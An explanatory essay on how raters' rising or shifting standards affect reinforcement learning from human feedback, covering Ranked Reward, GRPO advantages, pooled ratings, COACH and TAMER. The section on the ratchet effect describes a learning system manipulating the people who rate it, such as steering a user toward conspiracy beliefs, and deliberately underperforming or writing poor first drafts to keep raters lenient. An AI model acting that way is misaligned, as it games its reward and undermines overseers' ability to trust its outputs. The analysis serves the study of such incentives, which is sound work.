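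They also tried two of these strategies, differential feedback and diminishing returns, on the wheeled robot. The trainer used a games controller to send feedback of +1, +4 or −1, and taught the robot five behaviours, including following a ball and backing away from it. Each took less than two minutes to train, including the time the trainer spent checking that it worked. This shows that an algorithm built to treat feedback as a comment on improvement can learn from a trainer who uses these strategies, although the trainer here was one of the researchers. Nobody trained the robot with the same algorithm under a fixed standard, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot learned faster than it would have from consistent scores.

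### A program that competes with its own past

Programs for two-player games such as chess and Go can learn by playing against themselves, which gives them an equally strong opponent at every stage. They would learn nothing from an opponent so weak that it always lost or so strong that it always won. A one-player puzzle has no opponent to provide this balance, so *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) made the program compete with its own recent results.

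Ranked Reward trained a program to pack a set of rectangles or blocks into the smallest possible container. Each solution earned a score of up to 1, which meant a perfect fit. The method replaced that score with +1 if it beat a chosen percentile of the last 250 scores and −1 if it fell short. This is essentially the percentile schedule, except that it compares each result with more past results. Since the program solved 50 puzzles in each round of training, the threshold reflected roughly the last five rounds.

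A score equal to the mark earned +1 or −1 at random. If matching its usual performance always earned +1, the reward would not push the program to improve. A perfect score always earned +1, since the program could not improve on it.

Laterre and colleagues trained the program on ten-piece puzzles with the mark at the 50th, 75th or 90th percentile, and compared these versions with one trained on the raw scores. All three ranked versions learned faster and reached better results during training, and the 75th percentile did best. Laterre and colleagues think the raw scores made it hard to tell a perfect packing from the next best because the two scores, 1.0 and 0.96, are so close. A ranked reward can turn this small gap into the difference between +1 and −1.

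With the mark at the 50th percentile, half of the recent packings counted as wins, including many mediocre ones, and the program was slow to concentrate on the best. With the mark at the 90th percentile, few packings earned a positive reward early in training, and some poor ones persisted later. Laterre and colleagues compare this to playing an opponent who is too strong, so that you lose even when you play much better than usual.

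The results looked different when the trained networks were tested on other puzzles without the search that had helped them choose moves during training. The table gives the average scores for the smallest and largest puzzles.

| Training reward | Flat, 10 pieces | Flat, 50 pieces | 3D, 10 pieces | 3D, 50 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
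| 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
| 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

On the three-dimensional puzzles, every version with a moving mark beat the raw-score version by 0.05 to 0.10. On the two-dimensional puzzles, where the raw-score version already did well, the differences were small compared with the variation in the results, and the 75th percentile did slightly worse than the raw scores. The gentler 50th percentile did best overall. The mark that gave the best training results therefore did not produce the best learner, and a developer who chose a standard based only on progress during training could have made it too strict.

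A weakness of Ranked Reward that matters for raters is that it compares solutions to different puzzles. A good packing of a difficult set can earn −1 just because the other sets were easier. This did little harm in Ranked Reward because the puzzles were about equally hard. Prompts for a language model vary much more in difficulty, so a percentile taken across all of them would partly reward the policy for receiving easy articles to summarise.

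*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) cites Ranked Reward. GRPO gets a similar effect in today's language models. It compares each answer with the average for answers to the same prompt, which avoids the problem of unequal prompts, and that average rises as the policy improves. But GRPO can only learn from differences that raters or evaluators record. Laterre and colleagues had a finely graded score to rank, whereas eight summaries that all pass can't be ranked. This is one reason developers have built evaluators whose rubrics change during training.

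### When good work raises tomorrow's target

Economists have long objected to targets that follow performance. If a worker's good results lead the employer to demand more next year, the worker may prefer to hold back, a problem known as the ratchet effect.

Weitzman (1980) wrote in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* that economic planners almost universally based future targets partly on current performance. The manager of an enterprise then has to weigh a larger reward this year against a harder target next year. Planners set targets this way because a firm generally knows more than the planner about what it can produce, and the planner learns from its results (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*). Raters are in a similar position, since they learn what a policy can do from its outputs.

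Suppose a factory can make 10 units without special effort, or up to 14 with it. For the manager, the effort of making each unit beyond 10 is as bad as losing 6 in pay. The planner pays the manager a bonus of 10 for each unit above the target and deducts 10 for each unit below it. The first year's target is 10, and the second year's target is whatever the factory made in the first.

| First-year output | Net gain, first year | Second-year target | Best net gain, second year | Total |
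|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 40 − 24 = 16 | 14 | 0 − 24 = −24 | −8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 − 24 = 16 | 16 |

The manager does better by holding back in the first year. A manager who cared only about the first year would make 14 units, because 16 is more than zero.

We can state the condition more generally. Let s be the share of any extra output that the planner adds to next year's target, and d the weight the manager gives to next year's pay. An extra unit this year brings a net gain of 10 − 6 = 4 now and reduces next year's pay by 10s. The manager holds back if

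10 × s × d > 4

In the table, both s and d are 1. If the planner added only 30% of the extra output to the target, the manager would work at full capacity in both years. If d is zero, the manager never holds back, however much the planner raises the target.

People do behave like this manager. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites workplace studies from 1931, 1952 and 1979 that documented workers restricting their output. It adds that the problem also arises in capitalist firms, for instance when a company installs new equipment and has to learn what a reasonable pace of work is. In an experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects without labour market competition, but almost none with it. This is plausibly because workers and employers can exploit each other less when workers can leave and employers can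 hire someone else. A policy in training has no other employer to move to, so the result with competition is no reason to expect a weaker ratchet effect in training.

People taught by a percentile schedule could have the same incentive. *The Walking Interventions Through Texting (WalkIT) Trial* describes a plan to test percentile-based step goals against fixed goals in inactive adults. Someone who is paid for beating their own recent step counts has a reason to walk less this week so that next week's goal will be lower.

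The usual way of training a language model on ratings doesn't create this incentive, because it scores each output on its own. Suppose the policy writes a careful summary and a deliberately mediocre one in week one. The careful one scores higher, so the update makes similar summaries more likely. Careful summaries may score lower in week ten because reading them has led raters to expect more, but that later drop doesn't affect the week-one update, so d is zero in the formula.

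The same is true of Ranked Reward. A run of bad packings would lower the mark the program has to beat and make later rewards easier to earn. But the program isn't rewarded in one game for making the next one easier, so training doesn't encourage it to lose on purpose.

The ratchet becomes a concern when the training objective adds up rewards from before and after the rater adjusts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can influence the people who judge them. In one example, a recommender system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially hates the idea, so the system loses 100 points on the first attempt, but once he has changed, he gives it 100 points for each further recommendation of the same kind. A system that plans only one step ahead leaves him alone, but one that maximises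 the total over three or more steps has an incentive to change him.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than without it, over a long enough period it will have an incentive to cause the change. Holding back to keep a rater lenient has the same structure, because the learner accepts lower scores now in exchange for easier scoring later.

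A rising standard could reward a policy for holding back, even within a single training example. Suppose one person rates every turn of a long conversation, and training adds up the ratings. If a brilliant first answer makes the rater harsher afterwards, the policy could earn more by opening with an ordinary one. Rewarding improvement directly would be even riskier. If the reward is the gain from a draft to its revision, a draft worth 4 followed by a revision worth 5 earns 1 point, while a draft worth 2 followed by the same revision earns 3. Training would then favour bad first drafts. Scoring only the revision would remove that incentive.

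Judging each output alone prevents this kind of holding back, but not every attempt to influence a rater. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns more clicks at first but later makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose it, while one that optimizes over a longer period may learn to avoid it. They add that it is often hard to tell whether a system disregards future effects, so a developer can't assume that the ratchet is absent just because each output appears to be scored separately.

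## Which changes of standard alter what is learned?

A stricter rater gives lower scores, but lower scores don't always change what the learner learns. It depends on which scores the training process compares with each other. In the simplest model, each output has a quality q, the rater has a current level b, and the score is the difference between them:

score = q − b

A change of level raises b and doesn't change q. Similar models have been used for other kinds of repeated ratings. *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015) describes how Koren gave each user of a recommender system a rating bias that could change over time. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, model a reviewer's score as the sum of the system's true state, the reviewer's severity, and noise.

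### Scores compared within one update

Suppose a policy sometimes writes a plain summary, which scores 5, and sometimes a sourced one, which scores 6. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) shows that the gain per unit of probability moved from one answer to another equals the gap between their scores, which is 1 here. If raters raise their standard by 3 points, the scores fall to 2 and 3, but the gap is still 1, so the policy gains as much as before by shifting toward the sourced summary.

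In practice, the learner has to estimate this gain from the outputs it happens to sample. The basic method makes each sampled output more likely in proportion to its score. Suppose the learner adjusts the log-odds of writing a plain summary. Each plain summary it samples pushes this number up by 0.2 times its score, and each sourced one pushes it down by 0.8 times its score. The average push is

- before the change: 0.8 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 6 = −0.16
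- after the change: 0.8 × 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 = −0.16

Plain summaries appear four times as often as sourced ones, but each has a quarter of the effect on the policy, so anything common to both scores cancels out. The policy moves towards sourced summaries at the same average rate as before.

This holds only on average. A batch may contain too many plain summaries by chance, and a large constant in the scores then makes the update noisier. Most algorithms reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual score. If the algorithm learned its baseline from older scores, a sudden rise in strictness leaves the baseline too high for a while, and nearly every output scores below it. This may be partly why PPO, which learns such a baseline, can be sensitive to shifts in the reward.

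GRPO avoids the delay by taking the average from the group it is scoring. Four summaries with scores of 3, 4, 4 and 5 have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If a stricter rater gives them 1, 2, 2 and 3, the advantages are identical. *ViRA* (2026) proves that adding any constant to a group's scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the advantages. *SetGRPO* (2026) checked this on stored groups of answers and found no systematic change in the numbers used to compute the update.

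But the constant has to be the same for the whole group. Suppose the best of the four summaries goes to a rater whose level is 3 points higher. The scores are then 3, 4, 4 and 2, with the 2 going to the best summary, which now has the lowest advantage, −1.51. The other three summaries' advantages also change, although their scores did not. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that if one score is far enough from the rest, the differences between the others' advantages disappear.

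A constant shift in scores can also matter when a rater scores every step of a task and the learner adds up the scores. A three-step route with 2 points per step earns 6, and a five-step route with 1.5 points per step earns 7.5. If the rater takes one point off every step, the totals become 3 and 2.5, so the shorter route scores higher. Scoring each finished answer once avoids this.

### Comparisons made under one standard

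A change of level also has no effect on comparisons, which depend only on the difference between two outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Raters could therefore be stricter about one article than another without affecting what the policy should learn. They can also compare a summary from week one with one from week ten, provided they judge both at the same time.

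In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found this pattern in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors see answers from two anonymous language models and choose the better one, call a tie, or say that both are bad. They analysed about 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%.

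The ranking was much steadier. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The 95% interval for the total change in that share was −1.9 to +1.9 points.

This is better evidence than the short experiments with dots and virtual dogs that people become stricter over months, because the rise also appeared when the same voter judged the same pair again. However, the voters were volunteers whom the site tracked by network address, and they were not rating a model in training. Chen and colleagues also can't tell whether voters demanded more or noticed more flaws. The evidence that the ranking stayed stable is limited too, because the stronger model's share fell during 2023, when votes were few, and a flat overall share can hide opposite changes in individual pairs. The votes fit a change of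 level well, but some criteria may also have changed.

### Scores pooled from different stages

The rater's level no longer cancels out when a developer fits one reward model to absolute scores from different stages of training. Suppose a rater at level 0 scores an early summary of quality 5, and the same rater, now at level 3, scores a late summary of quality 7.

| | Quality | Rater's level | Score |
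|---|---|---|---|
| Early summary | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Late summary | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The late summary is better by 2 but scores 1 point less. If quality rises by Δq and the level by Δb, the measured gap is

Δq − Δb

If raters' standard rises by less than the quality of the summaries, the scores understate the improvement. Once the standard has risen by more than the quality, the better summary gets the lower score, and a reward model fitted to these scores will rate the worse summary higher.

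Zhang and Esposito found that stricter scoring hid improvement in an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of its interviews. After adjusting for differences between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito estimate that the agent improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026. But the raw scores levelled off when a stricter reviewer joined in May. This reviewer scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague on the same batches and took on roughly half of each batch, enough to lower the average by about 0.4.

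### Misplaced blame

Pooling early and late scores can also make a reward model penalize features that raters like. The model is normally trained on the text and its score, without information about how strict the rater was that week. It can therefore only fit lower late scores using features of the text, most likely those that became common late in training.

Suppose raters always give one extra point for cited sources, and all summaries are otherwise equally good. In week one, 10 of 100 summaries cite sources. By week ten, 90 of 100 do, and the raters' standard has risen by 3 points.

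| | Score in week one | Score in week ten | Average over both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | 5 (90 summaries) | 2 (10 summaries) | 4.7 |
| Sources cited | 6 (10 summaries) | 3 (90 summaries) | 3.3 |

Summaries with sources score higher in both weeks but lower in the pooled data, because most of them met the stricter standard. A reward model that uses only this feature would learn that sources cost 1.4 points. We can get the same figure by starting with the feature's true value and subtracting the rise in level times the difference in how often each kind of summary is late:

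1 − 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = −1.4

In this example, sources start to look harmful once the level has risen by more than 1.25 points. A real reward model can use many features, and it may link some of the lower scores to length, a more formal tone or anything else that became common late in training. Training on its rewards would push the policy back towards its early style.

GRPO can't correct this error. It removes errors that are the same for every answer in a group, but this reward model scores sourced answers 1.4 points lower than unsourced ones in the same group.

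The effect of a rising standard depends partly on the order in which raters see the outputs. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labeled items from research papers as annoying or not. One annotator marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The items appeared in random order, so this drift should have affected every kind of item about equally. In a training run, raters see outputs in the order the policy learned to produce them, so new habits tend to appear at the same time as stricter scores.

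Chen and colleagues describe a similar mistake about whole models. Seventeen of the eighteen unchanged models with enough votes had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, so someone who tracked each model separately would have concluded that those seventeen had got worse.

Comparisons would avoid the false penalty on sources, because raters prefer the sourced summary in both weeks. But a developer could reintroduce the penalty by turning old scores into comparisons, such as by pairing a summary that scored 5 in week one with one that scored 4 in week ten. Pooled ratings can be corrected, but this requires a fixed point for estimating how far the level has moved.

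### Moving a pass mark

Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't follow the simple model, because the rater reports only whether quality exceeds the pass mark. Suppose three summaries have qualities of 4, 6 and 8, and the pass mark rises from 5 to 7.

| Quality | Score at mark 5 | GRPO advantage | Score at mark 7 | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 6 | 1 | +0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
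| 8 | 1 | +0.71 | 1 | +1.41 |

The middle summary goes from rewarded to punished, even though GRPO subtracts the group's average. GRPO's normalisation removes only affine changes, which add a constant to every reward or multiply them all by the same number (*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, 2026). Moving the pass mark takes a point from the middle summary alone, so normalisation doesn't remove the change.

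Raising the pass mark changes which differences in quality affect the reward, but it never ranks a worse summary above a better one within the group. At a mark of 5, only the worst summary fails, so the policy can learn to avoid it but not to prefer the best to the middle one. At a mark of 7, only the best passes, so the policy can learn to prefer it but not to distinguish between the other two. If nearly every summary already passes, the reward provides little signal, and raising the mark restores it.

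Pooling pass-or-fail labels from different stages can still rank a worse summary above a better one. For example, a summary of quality 6 that passed in the first week would rank above one of quality 6.5 that failed in the tenth.

Scales with more than two scores behave partly like a pass mark because they have a lowest score. On a scale from 1 to 5, raising the standard by 3 points lowers a 5 to a 2, but a 3 can only fall to a 1. The gap between them shrinks from two points to one, and everything that earned 4 or less now gets a 1.

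Comparisons can also include a pass mark. In the model Chen and colleagues use, a voter rejects both answers if neither reaches the voter's threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. As voters became stricter, the share of votes that picked a winner fell by 1.62 points a month, while ties did not change. A "both are bad" vote doesn't show which answer was better, so stricter voters provide less information about the ranking even if their preferences stay the same.

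### Changing the criteria

When raters change what they value, the ranking of responses within a group can reverse. Suppose summary A scores 5 for clarity and 1 for sources, and summary B scores 3 for clarity and 4 for sources. If raters count sources at half weight, A totals 5.5 and B totals 5. If they count sources at full weight, A totals 6 and B totals 7. In a group of only these two summaries, GRPO's advantages change from +1 for A and −1 for B to −1 for A and +1 for B.

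No baseline can prevent this, because a baseline subtracts the same amount from both totals. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that when GRPO adds two rewards together, and one answer is better on the first but worse on the second, rescaling the rewards can reverse which answer gets the higher advantage. Switching from scores to comparisons would not help either, because a comparison under the new criteria would also favour B.

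Being stricter about one criterion can change the order of summaries only if it affects some totals more than others. If raters take one point off every summary's score for sources, all the totals fall equally and the differences between them stay the same. The order can change if raters give sources more weight, or if a harder pass mark for sources makes some summaries lose the point while others keep it. Zhang and Esposito warn that reviewers' severity differs from criterion to criterion. Subtracting one overall constant can therefore mislead a firm about which fault most needs fixing.

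A developer who checks only how well the scores separate the outputs could miss a change of criteria. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* gives the extreme case, in which an evaluator flips every yes and no on its rubric. This reverses the order of the outputs but leaves their scores just as far apart.

Criteria that keep changing can also make learning noisier. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the training of a model that writes rubrics. Different rubrics lead to different expected rewards, which adds variance to the model's updates and can make their direction swing back and forth.

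### Scoring against the current policy

The reward for an answer can also change while the evaluator's standard stays fixed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, reward each answer according to how many reference answers an automated evaluator judges it to beat. They argue that these reference answers should not come from the current policy. As the policy improves, its reference answers get stronger, and an unchanged answer beats fewer of them. The objective then changes during training, which violates an assumption behind ordinary gradient methods. Taking the reference answers from a fixed policy keeps the reward for each answer constant.

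The drift is real, but it applies to only one of the cases above. In this argument, only the strength of the reference answers changes. Each reference answer acts as a pass mark, so stronger answers raise the pass marks. The evaluator and its criteria stay the same, and no reward model pools old scores with new ones.

Replacing the anchors with newer, better reference answers can help, as raising other pass marks can. Suppose the anchors have qualities of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the policy now writes answers of quality 6 and 8. Both answers beat every anchor, so they earn the same reward. If the newer reference answers have qualities of 5, 7, 7.5 and 9, the first answer beats one and the second beats three. The first answer's reward has fallen from four wins to one, as Wang and colleagues would predict, but the better answer now earns a higher reward than the other.

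Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, identify a deeper problem with scoring answers against each other. Subtracting the group's average is normally harmless because one answer's reward doesn't depend on the others, but it does when the reward is the number of wins within the group. Comparing every pair among eight answers always produces 28 wins in total, so the average reward can't rise, however good the answers become. Gao and colleagues prove that, with such rewards, GRPO's update is in general not the gradient of any objective, so there is no single quantity that training steadily increases.

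This supports the concern about drift, but it doesn't show that the policy will get worse. If the evaluator ranks answers consistently, the best one beats all the others at every stage, so it always earns the highest reward. The risk is greater if the evaluator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because the policy could keep moving from one answer to the next.

Wang and colleagues' results slightly favour fixed anchors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model either with eight fixed anchors per prompt or by ranking eight current answers against each other. Before they added a voting step, the fixed anchors did better in 16 of 20 comparisons across benchmarks and training set-ups, by about 0.8 percentage points on average. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of drift, because the two methods also differ in which answers they compare and how often.

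Fixed anchors would not protect the learner from a change in the raters' criteria, because an answer could then lose to an anchor it used to beat.

The table gives the effect of each change, assuming that everyone who judges within one update or comparison applies the same standard.

| Kind of change | Kind of feedback | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Scores of whole outputs, compared in one update | None on average with a baseline; none at all in GRPO |
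| Level | Comparisons between two outputs | None |
| Level | Absolute scores pooled from different stages | Gap becomes Δq − Δb; order reverses if the level rises faster than quality; features common in late outputs can look harmful |
| Pass mark | Pass-or-fail scores in one update | Order never reverses, but different differences become visible and an output can go from rewarded to punished |
| Pass mark | Pass-or-fail labels pooled from different stages | A better late output can look worse than an early one |
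| Pass mark | Comparisons with a "both are bad" option | Fewer votes show which output is better |
| Criteria | Scores or comparisons in one update | Order can reverse, and no baseline prevents it |
| Criteria | Scores or comparisons pooled from different stages | Reward model fits a mixture of old and new preferences |
| Stronger reference answers, same evaluator | Number of reference answers beaten | An unchanged answer earns less; order holds if the evaluator is consistent, but different differences become visible |

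## Can a rising standard punish behaviour that was earlier rewarded?

A rising standard can punish behaviour that was earlier rewarded, and sometimes it should. A learner that has found a better behaviour needs to drop the old one, and a trainer can encourage this by criticising what once earned praise. The same criticism does harm when the learner has nothing better to switch to. Even without criticism, weaker praise can discourage a behaviour, because some algorithms treat it as evidence that the behaviour has become worse. Most of the direct evidence comes from small robots and game characters that people train in real time.

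### Criticism that follows improvement

The advantage has an exact definition. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. Let V(s) be what it can expect if it follows its current policy from the start. This is the average of Q over the available actions, weighted by how often the policy picks each one. Then

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

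Suppose a learner has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, and its choice doesn't affect anything that happens later.

| Action | Worth | Advantage if the policy picks the worst | Advantage if it picks the worst and best equally often | Advantage if it picks the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| Middle | 5 | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Best | 10 | +10 | +5 | 0 |

The middle action is worth 5 throughout, but its advantage turns negative once the policy's average passes 5. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage will therefore praise the action early and criticise it later. This is a change of level that never contradicts an earlier ranking, because the best action is always worth 5 more than the middle one.

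MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm around this idea, called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. In ordinary actor-critic learning, one part of the program chooses actions and another part, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. On average, this estimate equals the advantage. COACH drops the critic and uses the trainer's feedback f instead:

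Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of numbers that define the policy, α is the learning rate, and π(s, a) is the probability of the action. The symbol ∇ gives the direction to change θ to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions receiving more updates. Positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged.

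The proof that COACH converges assumes that the feedback equals, on average,

Q(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be any number that is the same for all actions in that situation. The advantage meets this condition. So would the scores of a trainer who compared every action with the best one and never praised anything, giving −10, −5 and 0 in the example. The trainer's level can rise during training, but the gaps between actions have to match the gaps in expected reward. The learner must also choose actions as often as its policy prescribes, and the proof promises only a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

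People can't meet the condition exactly. A trainer would have to know the learner's policy to give the true advantage, but can only guess it from what the learner does.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found another problem: COACH ignores discounting, which in many tasks makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. In their example, one route gives a reward of about 4 at once and about 14 in total, while the other gives about 10 at once. The second route is better if rewards lose more than 40% of their value with each step of delay, but COACH would still choose the first. Shah and colleagues proved that a corrected version converges under several kinds of feedback, including advantages. Their abstract suggests that COACH itself can fail with advantages too, but their section on the subject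 accepts the original argument that it converges.

### When weaker praise undoes a habit

An older method, *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), handles feedback differently. It predicts what feedback the trainer would give to each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. It learned quickly, clearing about 66 lines in its third game of Tetris, while the best self-taught program in the comparison had cleared 5 by that point. Some self-taught programs did far better after thousands of games.

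Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the learner improved, so they recommended learning methods that give more weight to recent feedback. In a later paper, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they acknowledged that they had not tested this expectation. They also pointed out that the learner's predictions don't have to match the trainer's scores, as long as they rank the actions in the same order.

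Recent feedback can upset that order, because the trainer scores only what the learner has just done. The prediction for that action moves towards the new feedback, while the predictions for the other actions stay where they were. In its simplest form, the update is

new prediction = old prediction + step size × (feedback − old prediction)

Suppose a robot's prediction is 10 for staying still and 5 for moving forward. It stays still, as the trainer wants, and the trainer gives it a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.6, the prediction for staying becomes

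10 + 0.6 × (1 − 10) = 4.6

This is less than 5, so the trainer's reward for staying makes the robot move forward next time. A smaller step size only delays the problem. At 0.1, the switch would take eight such rewards.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect in a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first showed it the ball and, when it stayed still, rapidly pressed a reward button many times, which added up to one large signal. Next, the trainer taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it with a single press, and it moved forward.

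The trainer had not become stricter and still approved of staying. Only the strength of the reward had changed, so any trainer who gradually gives less praise could cause the same failure. COACH avoids it because it has no target score to revise. For example, if a COACH learner with two actions stays 70% of the time, a reward of +1 at a learning rate of 1 raises that share to 81%.

The failure also appeared in more natural training. TAMER learned only three of the five behaviours that COACH learned, and even then the trainer had to keep repeating feedback for things the robot had already learned.

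TAMER failed to learn two behaviours, both of which the trainer taught in parts. In the first, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away when it got close, then taught it the same with the cylinder, so that it would travel back and forth between them. With TAMER, the robot lost some of the ball training while learning about the cylinder and drifted off course. In the second, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and gave it one large reward for arriving.

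Only the first failure is useful evidence about changing feedback. TAMER failed the second task because it gave credit only to actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, too short a time to cover the trip. In COACH, the large reward credited much earlier actions. With the researchers' settings, an action's credit took nearly four minutes to fall by half.

The study was also qualitative, with a researcher as the trainer and no reported success rates. Shah and colleagues later simulated a learner on a ten-by-ten grid and found that TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback, while their version of COACH did well, though they add that TAMER had handled such feedback in other experiments. In principle, TAMER should handle it if its predictions keep up with changes in the feedback, because the best action always has the highest advantage. It may go wrong if only some of its predictions are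 up to date.

### Punishment without direction

Once a policy has settled on one action, that action's advantage is close to zero, so a trainer who based feedback on the advantage would give none. The virtual dog's trainers nevertheless punished it when it repeated a passable route.

Negative feedback on an action doesn't show a learner which action would be better. Many policies use the softmax function, which turns a set of preference numbers into probabilities. In these policies, negative feedback on one action raises the preference number of every other action in proportion to its current probability, regardless of how good it is.

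Suppose the learner from the first example has mostly moved from the worst action to the middle one and has barely tried the best. The trainer, who knows that a better action exists, gives the middle action −5. The table shows the effect of one COACH update at a learning rate of 0.2.

| Action | Worth | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 15% | 19.8% |
| Middle | 5 | 80% | 74.3% |
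| Best | 10 | 5% | 6.0% |

Most of the lost probability goes to the worst action, because the learner is still more likely to follow its old habit than to do what the trainer wants. The average worth of its choices falls from 4.5 to 4.3. If the learner had taken the best action and the trainer had given it +5, a single update would have raised that action's probability from 5% to 21% and the average worth to 5.0.

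The convergence proof still applies, because it concerns the average over all the actions the learner might take. A trainer who compares everything with the best action gives the middle one −5 and the worst one −10. When the learner relapses into the worst action, the larger punishment pushes it strongly away. Averaged over many updates, the middle and best actions become more likely and the worst less likely. But four out of five updates push towards the worst action, and the correction depends on the learner relapsing often enough. A person who gives a few dozen pieces of feedback may stop before the updates average out.

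Punishment can work well when there are few alternatives. Knox and Stone observed that a TAMER trainer can steer the learner by criticising each unwanted action until the learner predicts less reward for it than for another action, which it then tries. This could also correct the relapsed learner above, if the trainer is patient enough to keep punishing unwanted actions. Ruling out one of three actions is informative, but a rater who rejects one summary rules out very little, since there are countless other ways to write it.

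### Later tests with games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to a neural network that learned from the images on the screen. Two of the researchers trained a Minecraft character to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. In the first task, the character learned even though most of the early feedback was negative. This fits the idea that punishment is useful when the options are few, as the character could only move forward, turn left or turn right.

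The researchers also tried the original COACH and a neural-network version of TAMER. Both neural-network methods, the new COACH and TAMER, learned to reach the block, but only the new COACH patrolled smoothly. Both sometimes forgot what they had learned. The new COACH nearly always recovered after a few more updates, but in some trials TAMER never did.

The original COACH sometimes favoured one action so strongly that no amount of feedback could change it. Arumugam and colleagues suspect that this came from mapping complicated images directly onto a few actions. The softmax formula may also contribute, because punishment lowers the chosen action's preference in proportion to the probability of choosing something else. At a probability of 99%, the effect is a twentieth of what it is at 80%. A trainer who raises the standard late in training may therefore be criticising the habits that are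 hardest to change. The new version counters this with a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out.

The algorithm also stores and reuses feedback, which creates another risk because an advantage is accurate only for the policy the trainer was watching. Suppose the trainer praised the middle action while the learner still preferred the worst. If the algorithm reuses that praise after the learner has settled on the best action, it pushes the learner back towards the middle one. The algorithm adjusts stored feedback for changes in how likely the action is, but this doesn't turn praise into criticism. The store had no size limit, so feedback from the first minutes stayed in it.

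Late in the patrol task, the character occasionally cut across the room after a few updates from stored feedback. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Outdated praise could have contributed, but they didn't test for it.

In a larger project, *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed scores that 50 people had given continuously while watching a program learn three games, for 5 or 10 minutes per game. They suspected that people reward exploration early on and penalise it once they expect the learner to head for the goal. They found nearly identical clips, at least 100 steps apart, that the same person had scored very differently. A rising standard would produce such differences, but so would careless scoring, and Ji and Chen don't report whether the later scores were usually lower.

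They remedied this by turning the scores into comparisons. They compared every pair within a window of ten consecutive clips, covering about five seconds, assuming that a person's standard changes little in that time. If two scores differed by less than 5% of the scale's range, they counted the pair as a tie. They then trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to continue the training without the person.

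A rising standard can punish behaviour that was earlier rewarded, but the feedback can still be consistent if the learner treats it as comparisons between actions. For example, a trainer might give the worst of three actions 0 and the middle one +5 early in training, then later give the middle one −5 and the best one 0. The scores for the middle action contradict each other, and the worst and best actions get the same score. Taken as comparisons, though, the feedback correctly ranks the middle action above the worst and the best above the middle. The comparisons will still conflict if the trainer's criteria change, for example from rewarding exploration to rewarding progress towards the goal.

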